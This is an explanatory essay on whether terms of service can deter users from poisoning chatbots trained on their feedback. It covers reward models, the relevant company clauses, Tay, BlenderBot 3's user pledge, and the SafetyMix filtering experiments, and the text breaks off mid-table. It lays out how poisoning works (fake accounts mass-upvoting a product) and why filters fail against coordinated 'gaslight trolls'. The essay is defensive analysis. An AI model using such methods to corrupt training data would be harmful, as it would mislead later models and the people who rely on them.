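# Can terms-of-service prohibitions protect AI models trained on user interaction data?

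## How user conversations become training data, and what the terms forbid

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how a piece of writing is likely to continue. Much of that text comes from books and the web. Many companies also train on interaction data, a record of what users type, the answers they receive and how they react. This data shows what people actually ask for, and it costs the company almost nothing to collect. It also lets every user slightly influence how the next model behaves. Some users are careless or hostile, and many others sincerely prefer answers that would train the model to behave in ways its makers don't want.

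People who use an AI chat product accept its terms of service, a contract with the company that usually incorporates a separate usage policy. Both documents prohibit certain conduct, so a company worried about bad training data can add a rule against supplying it. How much such a rule could help depends on what happens to a chat after the user sends it and on what the current rules cover.

### From a chat to a new model

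Companies describe only in outline how they train models on user conversations, and the details differ, but the process usually has eight stages: logging, consent, selection, labelling, reward model training, preference tuning, evaluation and release.

Logging means that the company's servers store the prompt and the answer, along with some facts about how they were produced. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives an unusually full list of what Google collects for its Gemini assistant: prompts, uploaded files, feedback, the generated answers, the steps the model took to reach them, interaction logs and device identifiers. A setting in the user's account then determines whether a chat can be considered for training. The company selects some of the eligible chats, typically dropping duplicates and spam and perhaps looking for subjects on which the current model does badly. Outsiders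 see very little of this. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grades developers on openness, gave xAI, the maker of Grok, a zero for disclosing the main sources of usage data in its training.

Labelling attaches a judgement to a chat. Often the judgement comes from the user's feedback, which the company uses as a training signal. Feedback is explicit when the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and implicit when the company infers approval or annoyance from what the user does next, such as carrying on, leaving or accepting suggested code. In other cases, paid staff judge the chat. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who assess whether an answer was low in quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange may notice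 that something is wrong, a check that is missing when the only feedback is a click.

The company next trains a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people judge good. Its job is to score another model's answers during training. In the standard version it gives each answer a number, r, and turns the gap between two answers into a probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

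Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements as closely as possible. When there is only a thumbs up or down on a single answer, the reward model can predict the chance of a thumbs up directly. Either way, it learns only from the verdicts, so if a thousand people preferred an answer for a bad reason, its score goes up just as it would for a good reason.

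Preference tuning makes approved answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The new model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the new model to produce answers that score higher. A small fault can become a large one at this stage, because a reward model that learned from thousands of ratings scores answers to prompts that nobody ever rated. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of approved and rejected answers.

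Finally, the company evaluates the new model on fixed tests, and often on a small share of live users, and releases it if the results are good enough. Users' reactions to the new model then enter the log for training the next one.

### How the data goes bad, and four ways to limit the damage

Poisoning means supplying data to change what a model learns. Suppose the seller of a herbal sleep remedy opens sixty accounts, asks a chatbot about insomnia from each, and gives a thumbs-up to every answer that mentions his brand. If the company trains on those ratings without checking them, the next model may recommend the remedy to people who have never heard of it.

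Feedback corruption is a wider term that covers any harm to a model, intended or not, from user data that misrepresents what its makers want. Suppose people who ask an assistant about their taxes tend to mark down answers that say they owe money, whether or not those answers are correct. Their ratings sincerely express dislike of the news, but the reward model still learns that "you owe nothing" is a better answer.

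A company has four main controls against this, which act at different stages. Prohibition applies to the user before there is anything to log. A written rule also gives the company a stated ground for later monitoring accounts, banning people and excluding their data. Filtering happens during data selection, when the company removes or relabels suspect records, or removes all records from suspect users, before training starts.

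Provenance tracking begins with logging the account, time, product and model version each training record came from. The company keeps that information attached to the record so that its engineers can look for the source when a released model misbehaves. When the company turns many people's ratings into a reward model, it can use robust aggregation, which combines the ratings so that a limited number of bad ones cannot move the result far. This method is weak against fake accounts because one party can pose as many contributors, as the sleep-remedy seller would by appearing in the data as sixty unrelated, satisfied users.

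### Which products train on chats by default

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT users outside Europe, the company may use prompts and answers to develop and improve its services, and users who don't want them used for training have to opt out. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same arrangement for Claude. Anthropic previously trained on a user's chats only if the user had opted in. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks revisions to such documents.

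Google uses saved chats to train its generative models while a setting called Keep activity is on. Google (2025) stated in an earlier version of its notice that the setting, then under another name, was on by default for adults, and *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* still described it that way in July 2026 (Martisiute, 2026).

xAI, the company that makes Grok, changed its name to SpaceXSI during 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let logged-in users choose whether their content is used to train models, but do not specify the default setting. People who use Grok without logging in, where that is possible, grant full training rights.

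Anthropic trains on conversations that a user has rated or its safety review has flagged, even if the user opted out. Clicking the thumbs icon is enough for it to store the related conversation. When a user with Keep activity off sends feedback to Google, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats, and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies. Implied feedback may also fall outside these settings. SpaceXSI's training choice covers users' inputs and outputs, but a separate clause makes "Usage Data" the company's property, which it can use for any lawful purpose, including product development.

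None of this does much to prevent poisoning. An opt-out removes people who would rather not contribute, but anyone who wants to change the model will leave training on their data enabled. The opt-out probably makes the problem slightly worse, because careful users who opt out withdraw good data.

In its *Commercial Terms of Service* for business customers, by contrast, Anthropic promises not to train models on the inputs or outputs of the customer and its users. This keeps the chats out of training at the second stage, which protects the model better than any rule about user behaviour could, because chats that aren't used for training can't poison it. A small gap remains because Anthropic may still use, "at its own risk", feedback that a business customer chooses to give about the service, and the contract doesn't specify whether a rating counts as feedback.

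The same tool can come under different terms depending on how someone accesses it. According to Anthropic, its programming assistant Claude Code comes under the consumer terms when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and under the commercial terms through a Team or Enterprise plan or the API (the interface for developers).

### Which clauses could cover poisoning

For people who do supply training data, the relevant terms are the companies' rules against abuse. Google's (2026) current US terms took effect on 30 July 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reproduces the clause on abuse. SpaceXSI's (2026) usage policy dates from August. The clauses that come closest to covering poisoning concern interference with the service, deception, automated use and accounts.

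| Company | Interference | Deception | Bots and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disrupting the service or bypassing its protective measures | Presenting output as human work | Automated extraction of data or output; sharing an account |
| Anthropic | Abusing, harming or disrupting the service | Using the service to deceive any person | Access by bot or script; sharing an account |
| Google | Abusing, harming or disrupting services; adversarial prompting | Fraudulent or deceptive use, including fake reviews | Spamming; fake accounts |
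| SpaceXSI | "Manipulating" the service; adversarial prompting | Misrepresenting identities, endorsements or other information | Access by bot; fake accounts |

None of these clauses mentions data poisoning or requires ratings to be honest. Whether they prohibit poisoning depends on how broadly one reads them, and some need a broader reading than others.

SpaceXSI's policy comes closest. It prohibits "manipulating" in a long sentence that ends by mentioning the company's systems, models and algorithms, but the grammar leaves it unclear whether the ban on manipulation covers them. A faked thumbs-up is also arguably a misrepresented endorsement, but the same clause lists signatures, credentials and forged records, so it is more likely meant for paperwork. In April 2026, when the company was still called xAI, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) contained a shorter list that already included manipulation.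 The current terms refer users to the policy for that list.

A dishonest rating of an answer is a sort of fake review, which Google also bans, but that clause applies across Google's services and seems more likely to be aimed at reviews of shops and restaurants. Another copy at ConductAtlas includes a ban on hiding who you are in order to break the terms, which would cover the sleep-remedy seller only if his ratings broke another term. Adversarial prompting normally means writing prompts that make a model misbehave immediately, whereas someone who poisons training data can write ordinary prompts and do all the damage with the ratings.

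Anthropic forbids using its service to deceive any person. A false rating goes into a training program, so it deceives people only indirectly, if at all, through the engineers who rely on that program. A broader catch-all clause covers conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type. Poisoning would surely qualify, but a user who read the clause beforehand could not have known that it applied to ratings. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses arising from their feedback, whether or not the feedback was honest. It is unclear whether a court would hold a consumer to that agreement.

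OpenAI can invoke its ban on interfering with the service, and it reserves the right to close an account whose use could harm it. Its *Europe Terms of Use* also ban misuse of the reporting and appeals processes, including by "manifestly unfounded submissions". This is the closest rule in any of these documents to a ban on false feedback, but it covers complaints about content and appeals against account decisions, not thumbs-down ratings.

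The sleep-remedy seller would breach Google's and SpaceXSI's terms as soon as he opened his sixty accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid account sharing and require accurate registration details, but their registration clauses don't limit how many accounts one person may open. If he worked by hand, he would also comply with Anthropic's ban on bots.

The clauses that explicitly mention feedback are about ownership. OpenAI may use feedback without restriction or payment, and SpaceXSI requires users to hand over all rights in it. Users also guarantee that they hold the necessary rights in whatever they type, but not that it's true. It's hard to see how they could, since people ask chatbots for fiction, argue positions they don't hold, and paste in other people's mistakes to have them corrected. A ban on dishonest ratings would be easier to write than a ban on false prompts, but it wouldn't cover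 the taxpayers, because their clicks were sincere.

Another group of clauses about training protects companies against copying. OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models from its output, Anthropic forbids using its services to train AI models, and SpaceXSI bans "distilling", which means training one model to imitate another. Google has a similar rule. These clauses govern data that leaves the service, so they don't address poisoning, which only requires putting data in.

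### Two comparisons of terms

Two studies from 2026 compared such documents more systematically. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, coded the terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) against the same list of questions, from the position of a consumer in the European Union. Five of the six companies stated outright that they train on users' inputs and outputs, while Google's terms were less explicit. In every case, the only control the researchers found for users was an opt-out. All six companies restrict what users may put in, make users liable for it, and threaten suspension or termination for a breach. Five forbid users to train models on the output, while DeepSeek allows it.

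Google, like Anthropic, makes an exception that lets it go on using some data after an opt-out. Google's exception covers feedback and is described in its privacy notice. AIAL's researchers were reading terms, and they recorded Anthropic as the only company with such an exception. Google's US terms also explicitly ban jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards), according to the clause ConductAtlas reproduces, although AIAL found such a ban in every set of terms except Google's.

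AIAL also found omissions that matter more for deterrence. None of the six companies explained which breaches lead to suspension and which to termination, or how serious a breach has to be. None described what the service is for, so users get a list of prohibited uses and have to work out what is allowed. All six mention automated filtering or detection, but none describes its methods.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They wrote out Anthropic's clause by clause because it was the most extensive, then checked the other four against it. Their overview has fifteen categories of restriction, from weapons to misinformation. Only four appear at all five companies: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and what they call platform abuse,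 which often includes breaching safeguards, evading bans and co-ordinating malicious activity. The rules mostly concern what people might do to each other with the output, and no category covers the quality of training data.

Davidson and colleagues mention poisoning once, as a subject of research. They write that current terms would prohibit studies showing how users can poison models, or how easily users can breach safeguards, despite the importance of such studies. This supports the generous reading of the abuse clauses, although they don't point to a particular clause. The vague wording that might cover poisoning also covers research into how it works, and their concern is that such wording scares off legitimate researchers.

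### What a prohibition needs in order to work

For a rule in the terms to keep bad data out of a model, several things have to go right.

1. The user knows the rule. Users tend not to read terms at all, as Davidson and colleagues note from earlier research, and AIAL counted seven separate documents in the terms for ChatGPT and five for Copilot.
2. The rule covers the act. Fake accounts are covered at some companies. Sincere ratings that happen to mislead a reward model are covered nowhere.
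3. The user cares, out of goodwill or for fear of losing the account.
4. Somebody notices the breach. When people used Grok to make sexual images of women and children around the start of 2026, Davidson and colleagues observed that it seemed to be users who raised the alarm, and not the company's own checks. Those images were visible to anyone. A false thumbs-up looks exactly like an honest one.
5. The company ties the breach to a person. Fake accounts get in the way, and so does use without logging in. Privacy protection can too: Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.
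6. The company removes the data. Banning an account stops further contributions and leaves the earlier ones where they are. The company needs no breach to discard a record, since users have no right to a place in the training set; SpaceXSI states that it is not required to use any feedback.

A rule deters people only if they know about it and care. When it fails to deter someone, the company has to notice the breach, trace it and remove the data. Neither deterrence nor enforcement works unless the rule covers the act. As a rough estimate, let c be the share of harmful acts that the rule covers, d the share of people tempted to commit them who know the rule and hold back, and e the share of the remaining cases in which the company catches the breach and removes the data. The rule then prevents c × (d + (1 − d) × e) of the harm.

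For the sleep-remedy seller on a service that bans fake accounts, c is one, and d is zero because he doesn't care about the ban. Suppose the company notices half of such schemes, traces half of those it notices, and removes the data in half of those it traces. Then e is one eighth, and the rule prevents one eighth of the harm. Perfect detection would raise that share only to a quarter. These figures are invented, but they give a fair idea of how little harm the rule prevents when each of the three steps often fails. For the taxpayers, c is zero, so no amount of monitoring changes the result.

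## BlenderBot 3: a chatbot whose users promised not to provoke it

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a weakness the company failed to foresee.

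The evidence is mixed on whether Tay learned racism from its users, as many people remember. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), suggests that it did: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." But Tay would also repeat anything a user typed after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. A press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a search of Tay's 96,000 or more tweets, attributed many of the nastiest to this copying. Some had another origin. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". It is unclear whether Tay picked that up from Twitter users during its day online or from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) asserts that Tay learned the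 phrases it repeated and had no filter, but Microsoft stated that it had built in a good deal of filtering.

Twitter's general rules applied to anyone who tweeted at Tay, but there is no sign of a rule written specifically for Tay. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* described a data notice on the bot's web page stating that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky put the burden on developers, arguing that they owe extra care when they release software that learns from the public.

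### The pledge

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot for adults in the United States, on 5 August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT appeared. The company planned from the start to retrain the bot on its conversations with the public. Users had to tick a box before starting. According to the magazine Input, they acknowledged that the bot was likely to make untrue or offensive statements, pledged to report any they saw, and agreed "not to intentionally trigger the bot to make offensive statements."

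In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, listed this agreement among the steps Meta had taken to protect people trying the demo. Its stated purpose was to protect users, and any benefit to the training data was incidental, which may explain its gaps. The pledge covers users who try to make the bot say something offensive, but not those who insult the bot or give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer. But the promise to report offensive statements is closer to a duty to give useful feedback than anything in the abuse clauses of today's large chatbot companies.

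Meta didn't rely on the pledge. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022), the technical report released with the bot, describes several other protections. A safety classifier checked each user message and each planned reply for unsafe content, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Meta also retrained the model in large batches instead of updating it during conversations, which gave its researchers time to inspect the data before it could affect other users. The report already included a plan to filter out data from bad users.

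Meta treated its rule against typing personal information the same way. It still ran software over the conversations to remove such information before training on them or publishing them. The terms clearly did give Meta permission to release selected conversations for research, unless the user unticked a box on the chat page. Most of what follows is public because of that clause.

### What the users did

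The press reported offensive replies within days. Pineau called them "painful" to see but noted that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's messages as inappropriate. Fortune (2022) found some other replies, such as the bot's claims to be a Christian and a plumber, more baffling than outrageous.

Xu, Ju and colleagues gave a much fuller account in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). They analysed 227,637 conversations from the launch until 17 November 2022, containing about 5.2 million messages. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. Then they paid online crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 of the messages, taking the majority verdict of three workers on each.

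| | All | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 227,637 | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Human messages judged good | 66.3% | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages judged inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages judged good | 83.1% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot messages judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Users sent inappropriate messages considerably more often than the bot did. If the sample is representative, they sent around 250,000 in fifteen weeks, although all of them had ticked a box promising not to provoke it.

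### Why these figures don't measure the pledge

We can't tell from these figures whether the pledge failed. Every user had to accept it, so there is no group without a pledge to compare them with. The pledge may have changed nothing, or there might have been twice as much abuse without it. Finding out would take an experiment in which only some users are asked to accept the pledge.

The adversarial label is also a poor measure of whether a user broke the pledge. It came from a classifier and a cut-off that Xu and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 2% raises the number of adversarial conversations from 60,128 to 94,513, and a cut-off of 1% raises it to 106,908, or 47% of the total. Even at 5%, a single flagged message makes a conversation adversarial if it has fewer than twenty messages. The count appears to include the bot's messages, in which case a polite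 user's conversation could be labelled adversarial because of something the bot said.

The classifier was unreliable on this data. Xu and colleagues scored it on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The version used during the deployment scored 51, and a later version that Meta trained on messages from the deployment scored 98. The comparison slightly understates the older version's performance, because the data excludes the replies it blocked.

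An adversarial conversation also isn't always a breach. Someone who swears at the bot out of boredom may not be trying to make it say anything offensive. A classifier can also miss a breach, because a user can try to draw out offensive replies with civil, leading questions about an ethnic group. The gap between 23.0% and 4.8% results partly from how the conversations were sorted, since sorting them by how many messages a classifier flagged will put most of the inappropriate ones on one side.

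Before the launch, Meta recruited a small number of users through advertisements, and Xu and colleagues recall far fewer adversarial conversations among them. After the press coverage began, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. The launch report describes the same terms screen, so the early users had probably accepted the pledge too. If so, the change came from who was visiting and why, and the pledge didn't prevent it.

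This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Xu and colleagues give no figures for the advertising period. Shuster and colleagues do, apparently for the same users. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages bad, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of all human messages, compared with 10.3% after the launch. The two groups of workers may have applied different standards, but the figures hardly suggest that users behaved better before the publicity.

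Xu and colleagues think the design of the site mattered. They contrast BlenderBot with LIGHT, a fantasy text game from an earlier research project that scored people on how well they played their characters. Most LIGHT users behaved well and wrote good messages. That isn't a controlled comparison either, since people who choose a role-playing game differ from people who want to see whether Meta's chatbot will say something insulting. But the score gave LIGHT players a reason to behave well in every message, while BlenderBot's users only had to tick a box before the conversation began.

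### Rude users who gave honest ratings

The effect on the next model depends on how reliable these people's ratings were. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking crowdworkers to judge bot messages from users' conversations. In standard conversations, the workers approved of 91.7% of the messages that users had liked and 84.8% of those that nobody had rated. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A thumbs-up in an adversarial conversation therefore still indicated a better answer, but less strongly than in a standard one.

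Among messages that users had given a thumbs-down for being off topic, workers considered 35.6% good in adversarial conversations and 38.8% good in standard ones, so they agreed slightly more often with users in adversarial conversations. They agreed less often with those users about messages marked inappropriate, considering 50.0% of them good, compared with 44.0% in standard conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was probably genuine.

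So whether users broke the pledge would have been a poor guide to whose data to discard. If Meta had identified everyone who provoked the bot and deleted all their data, it would have lost many honest ratings and kept the bad ratings from polite users. If the crowdworkers are right, there were many such bad ratings, because they saw nothing wrong with 54.4% of the messages that users in standard conversations had marked nonsensical. Most of these disagreements are presumably ordinary differences over what makes a good reply, which no rule could prevent.

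Neither Shuster and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues describe Meta punishing anyone for breaking the pledge. The company's filter used the ratings and messages themselves and did not depend on the pledge.

### Filtering by user and by example

The idea behind the filter is to look for people whose ratings don't fit the pattern in everyone else's. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared several versions. The one that did best in most of their tests works like this:

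1. Divide the rated messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a model on the rest.
3. Use that model to predict the ratings in the part it hasn't seen. Repeat this for each part, until every rating has a prediction beside it.
4. For each user, calculate how often the real ratings disagree with the predicted ones. If the share is above a chosen threshold, drop everything from that user.
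5. Among the users who remain, drop each individual rating that disagrees with its prediction.
6. Train the final model on what is left.

The second step must set data aside because a model trained on a false rating might reproduce it. Step 4 alone is filtering by user, and step 5 alone is filtering by example. Filtering by example misses some of a persistent troll's false ratings, because each one might be an honest mistake when seen alone. Filtering by user considers a user's whole record, but it also deletes the good ratings of someone who lies only some of the time.

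A gentler version scores each rating by combining the two kinds of evidence:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the model gave to the rating the user chose, g is the average of f over the same user's other ratings, and α is the weight given to the individual rating. The filter removes ratings whose trust falls below a threshold, so whether it keeps a rating depends partly on the user's other ratings. For example, if a rating has f = 0.6, and α and the threshold are both 0.5, then a g of 0.2 gives a trust of 0.4 and the filter removes the rating. If g is 0.9, trust is 0.75 and the filter keeps it.

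All of this depends on bad users misbehaving consistently. Shuster and colleagues found some support for that in the early BlenderBot data: people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. It also depends on each person using only one account. A troll who spreads his ratings thinly over many accounts leaves too little of a record on each for step 4 to examine.

### SafetyMix

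Ju and colleagues tested these filters on SafetyMix, a benchmark they built from messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled safe or unsafe in an earlier project. About 10% of those messages are unsafe. Because they knew the correct labels, Ju and colleagues could corrupt some and measure the damage exactly.

Each run used 200 training messages and 24 more for deciding when to stop training. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of one type. Standard trolls reversed 80% of their labels, which made about 40% of all labels wrong. "Master trolls" did the same with messages whose meaning was hard for a classifier to spot. "Safe trolls" and "unsafe trolls" gave every message the same label. "Lazy trolls" labelled at random much of the time. "Gaslight trolls" supplied only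 hard-to-spot unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on the mixture and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They weighted errors on safe and unsafe messages equally, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Filter | Helpers only | Standard trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
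| None (ordinary training) | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| By user and example | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, filtering by user and example reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Perfect knowledge would have reduced it to 8%, with some extra error remaining because removing the trolls' data leaves less to learn from. When the data came only from helpers, filtering raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it mistook some honest labels for malicious ones.

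Against gaslight trolls, every version based on deleting or reversing labels made things worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters fail because the data contains no correctly labelled examples of that kind of message. Roughly, if the helpers' half of the 200 messages has the same proportion of unsafe messages as the whole collection, it contains about ten unsafe messages marked unsafe, while the trolls supply about a hundred unsafe messages marked safe. A model that trains on most of this data and predicts the labels for the rest will tend to agree with the trolls, so the helpers' correct labels start to look like errors.

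The sleep-remedy seller would probably get past such a filter for a similar reason. Almost nobody else rates answers that mention his brand, so a model trained on fifty of his accounts would predict a thumbs-up from the other ten, and the filter would not flag their ratings.

These percentages are poor forecasts for a large chatbot, whose users would be very different from twenty imaginary ones, ten of them trolls. The researchers also deliberately chose a tiny training set, because the task would otherwise have been too easy to be informative. The reason for the failure probably does carry over. Filters that take their standard from the data detect people who contradict the majority on a subject, so they can't do much when trolls are the majority on it.

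Ju and colleagues faced the same problem again with real conversations from BlenderBot. Users hadn't labelled their own messages as safe or unsafe, so the researchers had to treat every message as marked safe, as in the gaslight case. They therefore used a safety classifier already trained on other people's data, so that the standard came from outside these conversations. They tested it on 527 human messages from 81 conversations, which crowdworkers had also judged. Taking a user's other messages into account again identified bad messages better than looking at each message alone. The test was small, and it measured how well bad messages were detected, whereas SafetyMix was about false ratings.

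### Raw, filtered and paid-for feedback

Filtering helped much less with BlenderBot's real ratings than it had with standard trolls in SafetyMix. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, then tested them on messages on which three crowdworkers had all agreed. The model trained on about 94,000 unfiltered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users was right 80.7% of the time. Dropping users who disagreed too often with the predictions raised that to 82.0%. Training instead on about 23,000 judgements by paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered feedback gave 89.2%.

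The most likely explanation for the small gain is that there was little sabotage to remove. If most users rate honestly, including many of the rude ones, the remaining noise in the ratings comes from disagreement and carelessness spread thinly across everybody, and removing a few users won't fix it.

Paid judgements were also far more informative per rating. In a separate comparison on validation data, a reward model trained on 1,931 of them reached 82.5%, compared with 80.7% for one trained on all the raw user feedback. With ten times as many paid judgements, it reached 88.8%, and adding the users' ratings raised that only to 88.9%. The test favours the paid data, because crowdworkers also supplied the answers that counted as correct. If users and crowdworkers want different things from a chatbot, some of the user feedback that this test counts as wrong reflects different preferences.

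Still, a company that can pay for a couple of thousand careful judgements has a reference point that trolls can't easily distort. It works without any promise from users, and whether bad ratings are malicious or accidental.

### Retraining the bot

Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of using the conversations to improve a small version of BlenderBot 3. The score in this table is the share of its replies that the reward model classified as good.

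| Data added to training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% |
| All human messages | 79.0% |
| All bot messages | 84.2% |
| Bot messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| Bot messages rated by a reward model trained on user feedback | 89.5% |
| Bot messages rated by the full reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% |

Training the bot to imitate everything people had typed made it worse. Toxic messages probably caused some of the decline, but Xu and colleagues point out that it may also have happened because people and the bot play different roles in a conversation. For example, people ask the bot for recipes, so a bot that imitates them may start asking for recipes instead of supplying them. The drop from 83.3% to 79.0% therefore doesn't measure the harm that trolls did.

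The larger gains came from using a reward model to rate every bot message as good or bad, including the great majority that no user had rated. Xu and colleagues then trained the chatbot on these ratings with the Cringe loss, which makes approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. A reward model trained only on users' feedback did nearly as well as the full one, at 89.5% against 90.4%, which is encouraging about the quality of public feedback. But the reward model also scored the results, and a chatbot trained on a model's ratings will usually score well with that model. The full reward model also did modestly better on a second check, which measured how closely the bot's wording matched replies written by members of the lab.

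Meta trained the full-sized model in three rounds and added more precautions. It used the improved safety classifier alongside the reward model, and ignored any prediction with a probability below 80%. It also discarded approved bot replies from the conversations of users who had sent unsafe messages. This last step resembles enforcement of the pledge because misbehaving users lost some of their influence over the next model, but Meta discarded the replies because a classifier had flagged the users' messages, not because the users had broken their promise.

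Crowdworkers confirmed the improvement when they compared the old and new models' replies in 213 conversations that Meta hadn't used to train the reward model. The share of replies they judged good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share they judged inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Members of the public also liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12% for the old model, though few of them rated anything.

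These results show that a company can train on data from an unruly public and end up with a better chatbot. They don't show how much of the improvement came from filtering, because Meta changed several things at once and didn't test the full-sized model without the user filter. The 213 conversations behind the headline figure also had safe contexts, so the figure doesn't measure how the new model responds to provocation.

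### What provocation was good for

Meta had another use for the messages it had asked people not to send. Its improved safety classifier scored 98, compared with 51 for its predecessor, because of judgements of messages from the deployment. Existing safety datasets came mostly from paid workers pretending to be hostile, and real hostile users differed from them.

The provocations also helped make the bot's own replies safer. Xu and colleagues found that training the small model on the reward model's outputs did not do this. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% of the retrained model's. They then trained the bot on conversations in which its unsafe replies had been replaced with polite attempts to change the subject. They also trained it not to change the subject in harmless conversations, since earlier attempts had produced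 a bot that did so constantly. With both changes, safe replies in the most adversarial conversations rose to 99.6%, with no loss in the general quality score. Safety was measured with the improved classifier, so the true figure may be lower, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

If everyone had kept the pledge, Meta would have had far fewer hostile messages. These can be valuable training data as long as the company knows they're hostile and doesn't teach the model to imitate them. The pledge didn't mention ratings, although the damage comes from wrong labels, such as a thumbs-up on an unsafe reply.

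### How far the results apply now

These experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and their filters relied on models that are tiny by today's standards. The SafetyMix classifier had 128 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A company filtering feedback in 2026 can use a far more capable model to read the whole conversation and judge whether the rating makes sense. That should help most where SafetyMix's filters did worst, because a capable model already recognises veiled insults. Like Ju and colleagues' ready-made classifier, it isn't trained on the new data, so its judgments won't change if a hundred users mark veiled insults as safe.

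An outside standard is less useful when no one can check the answer from the conversation alone. A strong model can tell that "you owe no tax" is wrong if the user has typed in all the figures, but it may have no way of knowing whether a herbal remedy helped somebody sleep. If most users sincerely prefer one style of answer, a filter that learned from their ratings will treat users who don't share that preference as suspect. Ju and colleagues also left open whether the errors that get past the filter would fade or build up over repeated rounds, when each new model learns from reactions to the last one.

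Fake accounts also remain a problem for filtering by user and for limiting what each account can contribute. BlenderBot's trolls had little reason to hide, since most of them probably only wanted to see what the bot would say. People with something to gain from changing the next model would try harder to hide.

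## Experiments that ask people to follow a rule

BlenderBot 3's pledge had no comparison group, and no AI company seems to have published a test in which only some of its users saw a rule. But researchers have run such tests on paid online workers, survey participants and newcomers to a discussion forum. Others have measured how many people read terms of service.

### Asking paid workers not to use a chatbot

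Researchers who pay crowd workers for small online tasks often need a person to do the work, but workers can save effort by pasting the task into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did this when given a summarising task that had no rule against it.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tested a rule against using large language models in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. The rule is a reasonable stand-in for one about chatbot ratings because it protects a dataset and nobody can tell at a glance whether a contributor obeyed it. In July 2023 they paid 720 people on Prolific, a platform for academic studies, to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups of about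 80, one for each combination of three versions of the instructions and three levels of difficulty in cheating.

One version of the instructions didn't mention AI. An indirect version asked for the "best human generated responses possible" in the worker's own words. A direct version told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor for it. To make cheating harder, the researchers showed some groups the abstract as an image, so there was no text to copy, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table gives the estimated share of workers who used a language model.

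| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
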